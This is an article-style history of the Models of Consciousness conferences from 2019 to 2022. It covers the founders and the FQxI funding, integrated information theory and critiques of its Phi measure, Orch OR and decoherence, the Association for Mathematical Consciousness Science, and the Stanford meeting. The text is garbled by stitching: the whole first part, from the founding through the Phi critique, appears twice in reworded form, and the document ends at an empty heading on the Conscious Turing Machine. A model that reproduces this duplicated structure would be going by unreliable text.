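# The Models of Consciousness Conferences, 2019 to 2026

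## Founding and the first conference at Oxford, 2019

Models of Consciousness (MoC) is a series of academic conferences on mathematical and other formal approaches to subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. It began at the University of Oxford in September 2019. Later meetings took place online (2021), at Stanford (2022), at Oxford again (2023), in Bamberg (2024) and in Sapporo (2025), and the organisers announced a seventh for Copenhagen in October 2026. The speakers come mostly from mathematics, physics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy.

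A formal model of consciousness is a theory precise enough to calculate with. It typically describes a physical system (a set of neurons, say, with rules for how each affects the others) and the possible experiences (perhaps as a space in which similar colours lie close together), and gives a rule that maps states of the system to experiences. The finding that activity in some brain region accompanies the sight of a face is not a model in this sense, because it gives no rule that applies to other cases, let alone to an octopus or a computer. Kobi Kremnitzer, a pure mathematician at Oxford and one of the founders, said in *The Math of Consciousness* (Stuart, 2022) that he was amazed that a theory with exact definitions of consciousness and experience existed. He added that nobody can test a theory unless it also specifies what consciousness does.

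By 2019 there were several such theories, but their developers rarely met. Four of the founders made this complaint in a grant proposal to the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on the foundations of physics. In the summary, FQxI's *Models of Consciousness*, they described mathematicians and physicists working "in isolation and outside of the academic mainstream". Consciousness research as a whole already had regular meetings. The Science of Consciousness (2018) describes its conference as the largest and longest-running interdisciplinary one on the subject, and The Science of Consciousness (2019), in Interlaken, was the 26th. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held its 22nd conference in Krakow in June 2018. The Oxford meeting was to be narrower than either, with formal method as its theme.

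### How the conference came about

Part of the network already existed online, through a seminar on the mind-matter relation that had run for 19 sessions over more than a year. Its hosts, signing as "Robin & Johannes", closed it in February 2019 and told participants that they were co-organising a conference at Oxford. Their message, Seminar Mind-Matter Relation 2018 (2019), in *End of Seminar, Conference, Mailing List*, also opened the mailing list to anyone with news of formal work on consciousness. The first names match Robin Lorenz, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, and Johannes Kleiner, a theoretical physicist at Hanover. Robert Prentner, who joined them on the conference team, had been due to speak in the seminar in November 2018, according to Seminar Mind-Matter Relation 2018 (2018), in *Talk by Robert Prentner next Tuesday*.

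Oxford provided an institutional base through the Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN), which the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2018) announced in August 2018. The network was a forum for researchers across the university to share work and look for funding. According to OMCAN, Kremnitzer led it, with the mathematician Jonathan Mason as "network champion", and the university's science division provided seed money.

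The conference grant of $48,522 went to Ian Durham, a physicist at Saint Anselm College in New Hampshire, with Kleiner, Kremnitzer and Mason as co-investigators. It was the smallest of the 14 awards listed in FQxI's *Zenith Grants* under "Intelligence in the Physical World, 2019". That programme, a partnership with the Fetzer Franklin Fund, paid out about $1.5 million in all. The founders proposed a conference series, and their long-term goal was to establish a research area on consciousness within the mathematics and physics communities.

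Kleiner's call for participation, *Conference Models of Consciousness, Mathematical Institute, University of Oxford*, set out two goals. The first was to uncover the formal structures beneath existing theories, so that researchers could compare and generalise them and design experimental tests. Kleiner wanted to do this without first taking sides in the philosophical disputes that had dominated earlier work. The second goal was to create a platform where people from different fields could find collaborators. Kleiner called a network of dedicated researchers a milestone of the project.

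The conference's organisers and advisers were Durham, Kleiner, Kremnitzer, Lorenz, Mason and Prentner. In the programme booklet, OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness* (2019), the advisory board thanks Kleiner in particular for leading the work. The booklet's welcome gives OMCAN's presence and the pleasant surroundings as reasons for choosing Oxford, and also mentions John Locke, the Oxford-educated philosopher often credited with the modern concept of consciousness. Oxford was meant to host the conference every two years, according to OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness Conference*, but the series did not return there for four years.

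### Four days at the Mathematical Institute

The conference ran from 9 to 12 September 2019 and had 37 talks. The abstracts mark eleven speakers as invited: William Marshall, Roger Penrose, Stuart Hameroff, Peter Grindrod, Jonathan Mason, Tim Palmer, Ian Durham, Adrian Kent, Yakov (Kobi) Kremnitzer, Mauro D'Ariano and Chetan Prakash. The timetable marks only nine as invited, omitting Hameroff and Durham, who had shorter slots. Five of the eleven worked at Oxford and three belonged to the conference team, so the first programme drew heavily on people close to the founders.

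Their talks had little in common beyond the use of mathematics. Grindrod described simulations of a cortex with a billion or more neurons and suggested that its internal dynamical states were candidates for feelings. Prakash instead took conscious agents as fundamental and treated physical objects as something like icons on their interface. Kent used toy models to ask why pleasure and pain should seem to have such evolutionary value if, on a purely physical account, we would behave the same without them. Quanlong Wang, a computer scientist, modelled a distinction from the Yogācāra school of Indian philosophy in a graphical language for quantum processes. Artificial intelligence was a minor topic. Four of the 37 titles mention it or machine learning, and of those speakers, Penrose, Aaron Sloman and Agne Alijauskaite all argued that current approaches fall short of the human mind in some way.

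The organisers set aside eight hours for discussion, with two one-hour sessions each day. In the first seven sessions, participants split into parallel groups across three rooms, each with a single topic, and the last session brought everyone together. The organisers chose some of the topics, and others came from questions that anyone could submit on the website Slido before or during the conference. Participants could vote for questions they liked, and moderators could block badly worded ones. The booklet also includes a passage by Isaac Asimov on the conditions for new ideas, in which he asks that everyone in a session "be willing to sound foolish". Discussion took up about a third of each day's programme, which was a sensible use of the time for a field whose members complained of isolation. However, the booklet describes only the procedure, so it doesn't show whether the most popular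 questions led to productive discussions.

Oxford put most of the talks online within about a month. The University of Oxford's *Models of Consciousness* (2019) has 31 recordings, all dated 13 October 2019, while OMCAN counts 32 on YouTube. The university's collection lacks six talks, including Marshall's opening lecture, which introduced the theory debated in much of the rest of the conference.

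### Phi, and the trouble with it

That theory is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi put forward in 2004. Most theories begin with the brain and look for consciousness in it, but IIT's proponents begin with properties they think every experience has, such as being specific (this experience and no other) and unified. They then ask what a physical system must be like to support those properties. Their answer involves a quantity called Phi, which measures how much the present state of a whole system constrains the system's own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. In strong versions of IIT, Phi is the amount of consciousness.

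Two on-off units, A and B, illustrate the idea. At each step, each unit takes on the other's previous state, and A is now on and B off. As in IIT, all four past states are assumed to have been equally likely to begin with. Given the present state of the whole system, A must have been off and B on. If the system is cut in two and each part is considered alone, A's present state carries no information about A's own past, because it depends only on B's previous state. The same holds for B, so the cut parts leave all four past states possible.

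| Past state (A, B) | Probability from the whole | Probability from the cut parts | Units to flip to reach (off, on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| off, on | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| on, off | 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| on, on | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Integration is the distance between the two middle columns. IIT 3.0, the version current in 2019, uses the "earth mover's distance", which is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Here that is (1 + 0 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1. If each unit copied itself instead, its present state would determine only its own past state, so the cut would lose nothing and the distance would be 0. Both systems carry two bits of information about their past, but only the first carries any of it as a whole rather than in its separate units.

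This is only part of the full calculation, which also requires repeating the exercise for the future, testing every way of cutting the system, and keeping the cut that does the least damage. The next steps are to work through all the subsystems and then find the scale in space and time at which the result is largest. The computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of components.

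Adam Barrett of the University of Sussex argued at Oxford that the speed of computing Phi is the lesser problem. A few months earlier, in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) had set computation aside and argued that Phi in its present form could not be a fundamental physical quantity, even in principle.

One reason is that nothing in the theory singles out a particular distance. For the two units, relative entropy, another standard way to compare probabilities, gives 2 bits. The earth mover's distance gives about 0.85 if the gap between states is instead measured in a straight line. These differences wouldn't matter if they were only differences of unit, as between feet and metres. But Barrett and Mediano point to simulations in which variants of Phi behaved very differently even on small systems. In such cases, the choice of distance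 can determine which of two systems counts as more conscious.

They also object that Phi requires a finite list of states, or at least a bounded range, so that all of them can be treated as equally likely, but a neuron's voltage has no exact upper limit. Phi also requires dynamics without memory, in which the present state alone determines the odds for the next one. Their example is a random walk that an observer records only as "above the line" or "below the line". An observer who knows only that the walker is above the line cannot calculate the chance that it will be there at the next step, because that chance depends on how far above the line it is, which depends on its history. Brain activity has this kind of memory at many levels of description. Since IIT requires a search over all levels, a single level that fails these requirements is enough to leave Phi undefined.

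Barrett's remedy was to keep the theory's insight but drop its identity claim. "Weak" IIT holds only that the neural basis of consciousness must reflect how informative and how unified experience is. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response stays local and stereotyped, while in waking people it spreads and varies. The perturbational complexity index, which measures this difference, has proved useful in assessing brain-injured patients. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, doubt that anyone would have developed the index without IIT, but they accept that the results fit weak and strong versions equally well, and arguably rival theories too.

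The newer IIT 4.0 has not removed the difficulty. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed Phi for any real physical system, and they object to the common description of brain measures as approximations to it. The measures are better called proxies, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error, and they have neither.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a different objection, that a dull grid of logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Phi if it is large enough. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who attended the Oxford meeting, wrote in *The Mathematics of Consciousness* (Backreaction, 2021) that in her opinion this "just kills the idea". Barrett and colleagues reply that, according to IIT, an inactive grid would only experience empty space that never changes, which is not a rich mental life. I find no flaw in that as a defence of the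 wider theory, but it makes a major concession by giving up Phi as a plain measure of how much consciousness there is. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear which aspect of experience Phi does capture.

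## Founding and the first conference at Oxford, 2019

Models of Consciousness (MoC) is a series of academic conferences on mathematical and other formal approaches to consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. It began at the University of Oxford in September 2019. Later meetings took place online (2021), at Stanford (2022), at Oxford (2023), in Bamberg (2024) and in Sapporo (2025). The organisers announced a seventh for Copenhagen in October 2026. The speakers come mostly from mathematics, physics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy.

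A formal model of consciousness is a theory precise enough to calculate with. It typically describes a physical system (such as a set of neurons, with rules for how each affects the others) and the possible experiences (perhaps as a space in which similar colours lie close together), and gives a rule for getting from a state of the system to an experience. The finding that some brain region is active when a person sees a face is not a model in this sense, because it gives no rule that applies to other cases, let alone to an octopus or a computer. Kobi Kremnitzer, a pure mathematician at Oxford and one of the founders, told Stuart (2022), in *The Math of Consciousness*, that he was amazed to find a theory with exact definitions of consciousness and experience. He added that a theory must also specify what consciousness does, or nobody can test it.

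By 2019 several such theories existed, but the researchers developing them worked largely apart. Four of the founders complained of this in a grant proposal to the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on the foundations of physics. The proposal's summary, FQxI's *Models of Consciousness*, described mathematicians and physicists working "in isolation and outside of the academic mainstream". Consciousness research as a whole already had regular meetings. The organisers of The Science of Consciousness (2018) called theirs the largest and longest-running interdisciplinary conference on the subject, and The Science of Consciousness (2019), in Interlaken, was the 26th. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held its 22nd conference in Krakow in June 2018. The Oxford meeting was to be narrower than either, with formal method as its theme.

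### How the conference came about

Part of the network already existed through an online seminar on the mind-matter relation, which ran for 19 sessions over more than a year. Its hosts, signing as "Robin & Johannes", closed it in February 2019 and told participants that they were co-organising a conference at Oxford. Their message, Seminar Mind-Matter Relation 2018 (2019), in *End of Seminar, Conference, Mailing List*, also opened the mailing list to anyone with news of work on consciousness, especially formal work. The first names match Robin Lorenz, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, and Johannes Kleiner, then at the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Hanover. Robert Prentner, who joined them on the conference team, was scheduled to speak at the seminar in November 2018, according to Seminar Mind-Matter Relation 2018 (2018), in *Talk by Robert Prentner next Tuesday*.

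In August 2018 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2018) announced the Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN), a forum for researchers across the university to share work and look for funding. According to OMCAN, Kremnitzer led the network, with the mathematician Jonathan Mason as "network champion", and the university's science division provided seed money.

The conference grant went to Ian Durham, a physicist at Saint Anselm College in New Hampshire, with Kleiner, Kremnitzer and Mason as co-investigators. At $48,522, it was the smallest of the 14 awards listed in FQxI's *Zenith Grants* under "Intelligence in the Physical World, 2019". The whole round, a partnership with a private foundation, was worth $1.5 million, according to the Fetzer Franklin Fund's *2019 Intelligence in the Physical World* (2019). The founders proposed a conference series, and in the long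 term they wanted to establish consciousness as a research area within the mathematics and physics communities.

In a call for participation, *Conference Models of Consciousness, Mathematical Institute, University of Oxford*, Kleiner set two goals. One was to uncover the formal structures beneath existing theories without first taking sides in the philosophical disputes that had dominated earlier work. This would let researchers compare and generalise the theories and design experimental tests. The other was to create a platform where people from different fields could find collaborators. Kleiner called a network of dedicated researchers a milestone of the project.

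The organisers and advisers were Durham, Kleiner, Kremnitzer, Lorenz, Mason and Prentner. In the programme booklet, OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness* (2019), the advisory board thanks Kleiner in particular for leading the work. The organisers chose Oxford because OMCAN was there and the surroundings were pleasant, and as a tribute to John Locke, the Oxford-educated philosopher often credited with the modern concept of consciousness. They planned to return to Oxford every two years, according to OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness Conference*, but the series next returned there after four.

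### Four days at the Mathematical Institute

The conference ran from 9 to 12 September 2019 and had 37 talks. The abstracts list eleven speakers as invited: William Marshall, Roger Penrose, Stuart Hameroff, Peter Grindrod, Jonathan Mason, Tim Palmer, Ian Durham, Adrian Kent, Yakov (Kobi) Kremnitzer, Mauro D'Ariano and Chetan Prakash. The timetable lists only nine of them as invited, leaving out Hameroff and Durham, who had shorter slots. Five of the eleven worked at Oxford and three belonged to the conference team, so the first programme relied heavily on people close to the founders.

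Their talks had little in common beyond the use of mathematics. Grindrod described simulations of a cortex with a billion or more neurons and suggested that its internal dynamical states were candidates for feelings. Prakash instead took conscious agents as fundamental and treated physical objects as something like icons on their interface. Kent used toy models to ask why pleasure and pain seem so useful in evolution if, on a purely physical account, we would behave the same without them. Quanlong Wang, a computer scientist, modelled a distinction from the Yogācāra school of Indian philosophy in a graphical language for quantum processes. Only four of the 37 titles mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, and three of those four speakers (Penrose, Aaron Sloman and Agne Alijauskaite) argued that current approaches miss something in the human mind.

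The organisers set aside eight hours for discussion, more than a quarter of the working time. Seven of the eight sessions split the participants into parallel groups across three rooms, each with a single topic, and the last brought everyone together. The team chose some of the topics, and others came from questions that anyone could submit and vote for on the website Slido, before or during the conference. Moderators could block badly worded questions. The booklet includes a passage from Isaac Asimov on how people get new ideas, in which he asks that everyone in a session "be willing to sound foolish". Setting aside this much time for discussion was sensible for people who complained of isolation, though the vote did not necessarily favour productive questions.

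Oxford put most of the talks online within about a month. The University of Oxford's *Models of Consciousness* (2019) has 31 recordings, all dated 13 October 2019, while OMCAN counts 32 on YouTube. Marshall's opening lecture, which introduced the theory that many of the other speakers later argued about, is among the six talks missing from the university's collection.

### Phi, and the trouble with it

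The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi put forward integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. He and his colleagues begin with properties that they take every experience to have, such as being specific (this experience and no other) and unified, and then ask what a physical system must be like to support them. Most researchers instead begin with the brain and look for consciousness in it. Tononi and his colleagues' answer involves a quantity called Phi, which measures how far the present state of a whole system constrains the system's own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. In strong versions of IIT, Phi is identical to the amount of consciousness.

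Two on-off units, A and B, can illustrate the idea. They swap states at each step, and A is now on and B is off. The theory requires treating all four possible past states as equally likely beforehand. The present state of the whole system then leaves only one possibility: A was off and B was on. If the system is cut in two and each part is considered alone, A's present state depends on B's past state, so it carries no information about A's own past, and the same holds for B. The separate parts therefore leave all four past states possible.

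| Past state (A, B) | Probability from the whole | Probability from the cut parts | Units to flip to reach (off, on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| off, on | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| on, off | 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| on, on | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Integration is the distance between the two probability columns. IIT 3.0, the current version in 2019, measures it with the "earth mover's distance", which is the minimum amount of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. Here that is (1 + 0 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1. If each unit copied itself instead, A's present state would reveal only A's past state and B's only B's, so the cut would lose no information and the distance would be 0. Both systems carry two bits of information about their past, but only the first carries any of it as a whole rather than in its separate units.

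The full calculation also repeats this exercise for the future, tries every way of cutting the system to find the cut that disrupts the system least, and works through all the subsystems. It then searches for the scale in space and time at which the result is largest. The computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of components.

Adam Barrett of the University of Sussex argued at Oxford that Phi has a deeper problem than being slow to compute. A few months earlier, Barrett and Mediano (2019) had written in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that Phi in its present form could not, in their view, be a fundamental physical quantity even in principle.

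One reason is that the theory doesn't specify which distance to use. For the two units, relative entropy, another standard way to compare probabilities, gives 2 bits, while the earth mover's distance gives about 0.85 if the gap between states is instead measured in a straight line. These differences would be harmless if the measures differed only in scale, as feet and metres do. But Barrett and Mediano point to simulations in which variants of Phi behaved very differently even on small systems. In such cases, the choice of distance can determine which of two systems counts as more conscious.

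They also object that Phi requires a finite list of states, or at least a bounded range, so that one can treat all of them as equally likely, but a neuron's voltage has no exact upper limit. Phi also requires dynamics without memory, in which the present state alone fixes the odds for the next one. Their example of dynamics with memory is a random walk that an observer records only as "above the line" or "below the line". An observer who knows only that the walker is above the line cannot work out the chance that it will be there at the next step, because that depends on how far above the line it is, and so on its history. Brain activity has this kind of memory at many levels of description. Since the calculation of Phi searches all levels, Phi is undefined if even one level fails either requirement.

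Barrett proposed a "weak" IIT, which drops the claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information and holds only that the neural basis of consciousness must reflect how informative and how unified experience is. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. The response stays local and stereotyped in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, but spreads and varies in waking people. Clinicians have used an index of that difference, the perturbational complexity index, to assess brain-injured patients. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, doubt that anyone would have developed the index without some version of IIT, but accept that the results fit weak and strong versions equally well, and arguably fit rival theories too.

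The newer IIT 4.0 still has this difficulty. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed Phi for any real physical system, and they object to the habit of calling brain measures approximations of it. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error, and because these measures have neither, "proxy" is the better word.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection, that a simple grid of logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Phi if it is large enough. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who attended the Oxford meeting, wrote in Backreaction's *The Mathematics of Consciousness* (2021) that such systems show Phi to be uninformative about consciousness, which in her opinion "just kills the idea". Barrett and colleagues reply that, according to IIT, an inactive grid would experience only unchanging empty space, which is not a rich experience.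 This is a fair defence of the wider theory, but it gives up Phi as a plain measure of how much consciousness there is, and Barrett and colleagues concede that it is unclear which aspect of experience Phi does capture.

### What kind of mathematical object is an experience?

Sean Tull, an Oxford computer scientist, set out to rebuild the foundations of IIT because of its technical problems. Tononi's group had explained the theory largely through examples, and in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, Kleiner and Tull (2020) complain that this obscures its essential features. They define a generalised IIT as a map from physical systems to "experience spaces". The map assigns each system the space of experiences it could have, and each state of the system the experience it has in that state.

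The map needs surprisingly little. A physical system must have states, subsystems and a list of ways to cut it. An experience must have an intensity, there must be a distance between any two experiences, and it must be possible to scale an experience up or down. Integration is then

φ(e) = the smallest distance d(e, e_z) over all cuts z,

where e belongs to the whole and e_z is what remains of it after the cut z. (For the two units there is one cut, and φ is 1.) The algorithm uses this formula first on each subsystem, to find the causes and effects that resist cutting most, and then on the whole collection of those results, to find which part of the system is conscious and what it experiences. Phi is the intensity of that experience.

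The definition doesn't mention neurons or logic gates, so Tull could start from any suitable "process theory", a description of physics that represents systems as wires and processes as boxes that can be joined end to end or side by side. Starting from classical processes gives the usual IIT, and starting from quantum processes gives a quantum version that Paolo Zanardi and colleagues had already proposed. Tull and Kleiner worked this out in *Integrated Information in Process Theories* (2020).

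Generalizing the theory makes its assumptions explicit but does not fix its problems. The theorist must still supply the distance d, so Barrett's objection that the choice of distance is arbitrary still applies. To deal with memory, Kleiner and Tull later suggested working with entire future trajectories. Barrett and colleagues reply that one must still calculate how one part evolves when another part's present state is unknown, and that a guess about the present state is not enough when the past also matters.

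Some of those assumptions are odd. A notion of nearness among colours seems reasonable, since orange lies between red and yellow, but it is much less obvious that one can multiply a pain by 1.7. Kleiner and Tull include scaling because the IIT algorithm needs it, not because anyone has found it in experience. Kleiner's talk at Oxford was about which mathematical structure should represent experience in any formal theory, and what would justify the choice.

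Existing models had simply chosen a mathematical structure for experience. Kleiner, building on Thomas Nagel's and David Chalmers's accounts of subjective experience, sought to derive the structure from relations between qualia, the individual qualities of experience. Kleiner's *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) relies on "collatable" relations, roughly those that different people can compare. IIT is a test case for this approach. It represents an experience as a list of "concepts" whose length can differ between systems, so comparing two subjects requires further explanation. The question of which structure experience has later became the title of *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), and spaces of experience became a regular subject at later conferences.

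### Gravity, collapse and warm brains

In his lecture, Penrose argued, with examples from chess and mathematics, that conscious understanding is different in kind from computation. Yet the brain obeys physical laws, and computers can simulate most known laws extremely well. If both are true, the non-computable ingredient must lie where physics is incomplete. Penrose places it in the collapse of the wave function, when a quantum system in a superposition of several states ends up in one of them. He thinks collapse is a real event caused by gravity, and supposes that each collapse comes with a moment of "proto-consciousness". Full consciousness would need vast numbers of these events in the right arrangement, which is why the theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Someone who thinks understanding is a kind of computation would reject his first premise, and so would have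 no reason to look for an explanation in quantum gravity.

Hameroff, of the University of Arizona, supplies the biology. He locates the superpositions in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons, and his abstract has the relation that fixes their lifetime:

E = ħ/t

Here t is the time until collapse, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the superposition, which grows with the mass involved and the distance between its alternative positions. The larger E is, the sooner the collapse happens. Collapse after a fortieth of a second, the interval that early versions of the theory gave for conscious moments, requires about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, and collapse after a microsecond requires about 10⁻²⁸ joules.

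Orch OR requires a superposition to survive until gravity collapses it, but brains are warm and wet, and contact with surrounding molecules destroys quantum coherence, a process physicists call decoherence. Hossenfelder writes on Backreaction that the superposition would have to last at least about a microsecond. Max Tegmark calculated in *Physical Review E* in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last around 10⁻¹³ seconds (Hossenfelder's summary gives an even shorter time, about a femtosecond). For gravity to cause collapse within 10⁻¹³ seconds, the self-energy would have to be about ten million times larger than for a collapse after a microsecond.

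Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in the same journal in 2002. They argued that Tegmark had analysed a travelling pulse along the microtubule, whereas Orch OR concerns proteins in two shapes at once. Using a smaller separation and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water and the gel around microtubules could extend it. Their calculated time is longer than a microsecond but at least 250 times shorter than a fortieth of a second, so for the slower conscious moments the theory depends on the extra shielding from the water and gel.

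At Oxford, Hameroff presented a simulation as evidence for Orch OR. He and his colleagues had modelled the interactions among 86 ring-shaped structures in tubulin, the protein of microtubules, and found oscillations with a peak at 613 terahertz. Eight simulated anaesthetics each abolished the peak and damped the spectrum in proportion to their potency, while gases that bind in the same places without causing anaesthesia did not. Hameroff concluded that Orch OR has better experimental support than any other theory of consciousness. However, the simulation bears on where anaesthetics act and does not establish that gravity collapses quantum states in neurons. In 2020 FQxI awarded $78,000 to Catalina Curceanu and two colleagues to test the theory's physical basis.

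Kremnitzer's talk reversed the relation between collapse and consciousness. In a model he built with Andre Ranchin, a quantum version of integrated information causes collapse, and the more of it a system has, the faster its superpositions disappear. The model was more clearly falsifiable than most proposals at the conference. Kremnitzer told Stuart that such a model predicts slight extra heat, which physicists can look for, and that if it is right, large quantum computers will never work.

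Hossenfelder thought all the approaches were "way too simple to be correct" and at best first steps. She doubted IIT because some very simple system might score highly on it, and she had the same doubt about Ramón Guevara Erra's proposal, which ties consciousness to the number of possible configurations of interactions between brain networks. The organisers invited participants to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Entropy*. In its 2020 round, FQxI gave Tull, Wang, Kleiner and the Oxford computer scientist Bob Coecke $108,573 for work on categorical theories of consciousness, and Kremnitzer $196,232 towards a research centre at Oxford, about four times what it had granted for the conference series.

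## A society, an online meeting and Stanford, 2021–2022

The online seminar that had helped bring the founders together returned in April 2020. Kleiner (2020) announced it in *New Online Seminar Series* as a joint project with "Joanna, Xerxes, Sean and Robin". This time the group wanted more critical discussion of what mathematics adds to neuroscience and philosophy. By the end of the year its members and their colleagues were also running journal issues and planning further conferences, and they set up the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) to coordinate this work.

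The constitution of the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science is dated 8 January 2021. According to the association, a growing number of researchers expected mathematical models to play a significant part in explaining consciousness, and the conferences, workshops, seminars and special issues needed coordination. Its five goals are to connect researchers, support undogmatic work of good quality, guide the field, publicise it, and raise money for it. The founders included helping "to avoid and resolve personal conflicts" as part of guiding the field. They described mathematical work as a complement to other research on consciousness, not a replacement for it.

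Lenore Blum, a mathematician and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the society's first president, according to the World Science Festival's *Lenore Blum*. She had not been on the 2019 conference team. From 2021 the conferences belonged to the society, and OMCAN, the Oxford network that had hosted the first conference, became a partner.

### Two journal collections

The organisers had promised participants in the first conference a special issue of the journal *Entropy*. Kleiner (2019), in *Special Issue at Entropy Journal*, opened it to everyone else that November. The guest editors were Durham, Kleiner, Kremnitzer, Mason and Prentner, all of the 2019 team except Lorenz. They required authors to say what they meant by "consciousness", to include the essential mathematics and to explain why they had chosen one structure over another. They ruled out papers that "merely gesture"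 at a mathematical structure. Authors also had to pay 1,600 Swiss francs. Kleiner apologised for the charge and offered to try to reduce it in a few cases.

At least two of the Oxford talks became papers in *Entropy* in 2020. Kleiner's talk was on how to represent experience mathematically, and University of Oxford Podcasts lists Durham's as *Toward a formal model of free will*.

The second collection, a "research topic" across three Frontiers journals, developed alongside the online seminar. Xerxes Arsiwalla, Kleiner, Sean Tull, Pedro Resende and Kremnitzer edited it, and it contains six papers besides their editorial. In *Mathematical and empirical foundations of models of consciousness*, Arsiwalla, Kleiner, Tull and colleagues (2023) wrote that the field still lacked a framework comparable to theoretical physics or computational biology. Two of the six papers continue work from the Oxford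 conference. One presents Kleiner and Tull's general version of IIT, and in the other Peter Grindrod and a co-author simulate a cortex with about ten billion nodes.

The other four came from outside that programme. Two, by Edmund Rolls, concern causation between brain and mind. He holds that a mental event and the neural events underlying it happen at the same time and are one computation at two levels of description, so neither causes the other. Adam Safron combined IIT with two rival theories. The mathematician Jürgen Jost suggested in *Information Theory and Consciousness* (2021) that the felt qualities of experience result from efficient compression of what we have learned. The collection was small, and two of its editors wrote one of the papers, but most of its authors were not on the conference team.

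### Online, then California

The second conference, MoC2, took place online from 27 to 30 September 2021. OMCAN described it as both a conference in its own right and a "primer" for a meeting at Stanford the next summer. The organisers scheduled each day so that people in Europe and the United States could attend together, and kept the earlier mix of invited talks, contributed talks and discussion. One contribution was a category-theoretic model of experienced time. At Stanford, Shanna Dobson, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, extended the model to include branching time, for plans and memories, and several simultaneous streams, for people who experience themselves as more than one self.

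MoC3 ran from 5 to 9 September 2022 at Stanford's alumni centre, at the invitation of the university's Center for the Explanation of Consciousness. According to OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022), Mason led the team, which brought back all six members from 2019 and added Paul Skokowski of the host centre and Wanja Wiese, a philosopher at Bochum. The first day was an excursion, either a 10.5-mile hike or a trip to the beach. The society raised €5,700 from a levy on registration fees to offset 247.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which it equated to about 40 return flights from Europe and 20 within the United States.

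Four tutorials took place online on 30 August, the week before. Wiese taught philosophy of consciousness, Tull category theory and Durham research methods, while Larissa Albantakis and William Marshall introduced the new version of IIT. The tutorials made sense because few people know all four subjects and the programme assumed some knowledge of each.

The main conference had 45 talks over four days, many of them in two parallel tracks, and seven lightning talks with posters. The organisers also printed the abstract of Oleg Soloviov, a Ukrainian researcher who had turned down a slot because of the war. The nine invited speakers were Kremnitzer, Skokowski, Grindrod, Giulio Tononi, Donald Hoffman, Ryota Kanai, Lucia Melloni, Katie Warnaby and David Eagleman. The last three study brains and perception by experiment, which made the invited programme less purely theoretical than in 2019. Warnaby,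 for example, presented evidence that people under anaesthesia lose contact with the outside world when the brain's slow waves, at about one cycle per second, stop growing as the dose increases.

### Tononi's keynote and the data

Tononi, the originator of IIT, presented version 4.0 of the theory in the keynote. Version 4.0 includes a new measure of information, which he described as the only one consistent with the theory's axioms. This answers the complaint that Phi depends on an arbitrary choice of distance, but only for someone who accepts the axioms and their translation into mathematics. The measure does not address the separate objections about memory and unbounded states.

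Alexander Maier, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt, argued that IIT was already doing well in laboratory tests. An earlier team had applied the equations of IIT 3.0 directly to recordings from invertebrates and could distinguish waking from anaesthesia. Maier's group did the same with mammals, including humans, using data ranging from single neurons to whole-brain scans. The results fitted the theory every time. But a recording captures only a small part of a brain or a blurred picture of it, so a value calculated from it is at best what Barrett and colleagues call a proxy for Phi.

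Carlotta Langer, of Hamburg University of Technology, addressed a more awkward consequence of the theory, that the better an agent's body fits its world, the less conscious the agent would be. A body well suited to its task leaves less for the controller to do (good legs do some of the work of walking), and earlier studies had found that integrated information then falls. Langer proposed that integration is needed to predict the next sensory state, and simulations of simple agents supported this. If so, a well-adapted animal would still need integration to learn.

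In an experiment on the structure of experience, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University asked whether your red could be my green. The study's premise was that a colour's relations to all other colours might determine what that colour is like. With 93 colours there are 4,278 pairs, too many for one person to judge, so 487 people online each rated the similarity of some of them. The researchers pooled the ratings at random into two independent tables, removed the labels, and had an algorithm match the tables using only their patterns of similarity. It paired the colours almost perfectly. A perfectly symmetrical colour space would have allowed several equally good matches, including one that swapped red and green.

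The result makes a simple swap of red and green much harder to defend. However, each table combines data from many people, so the experiment did not compare one person's colours with another's. It also can't test its premise that two people who share every similarity judgement see the same colours.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

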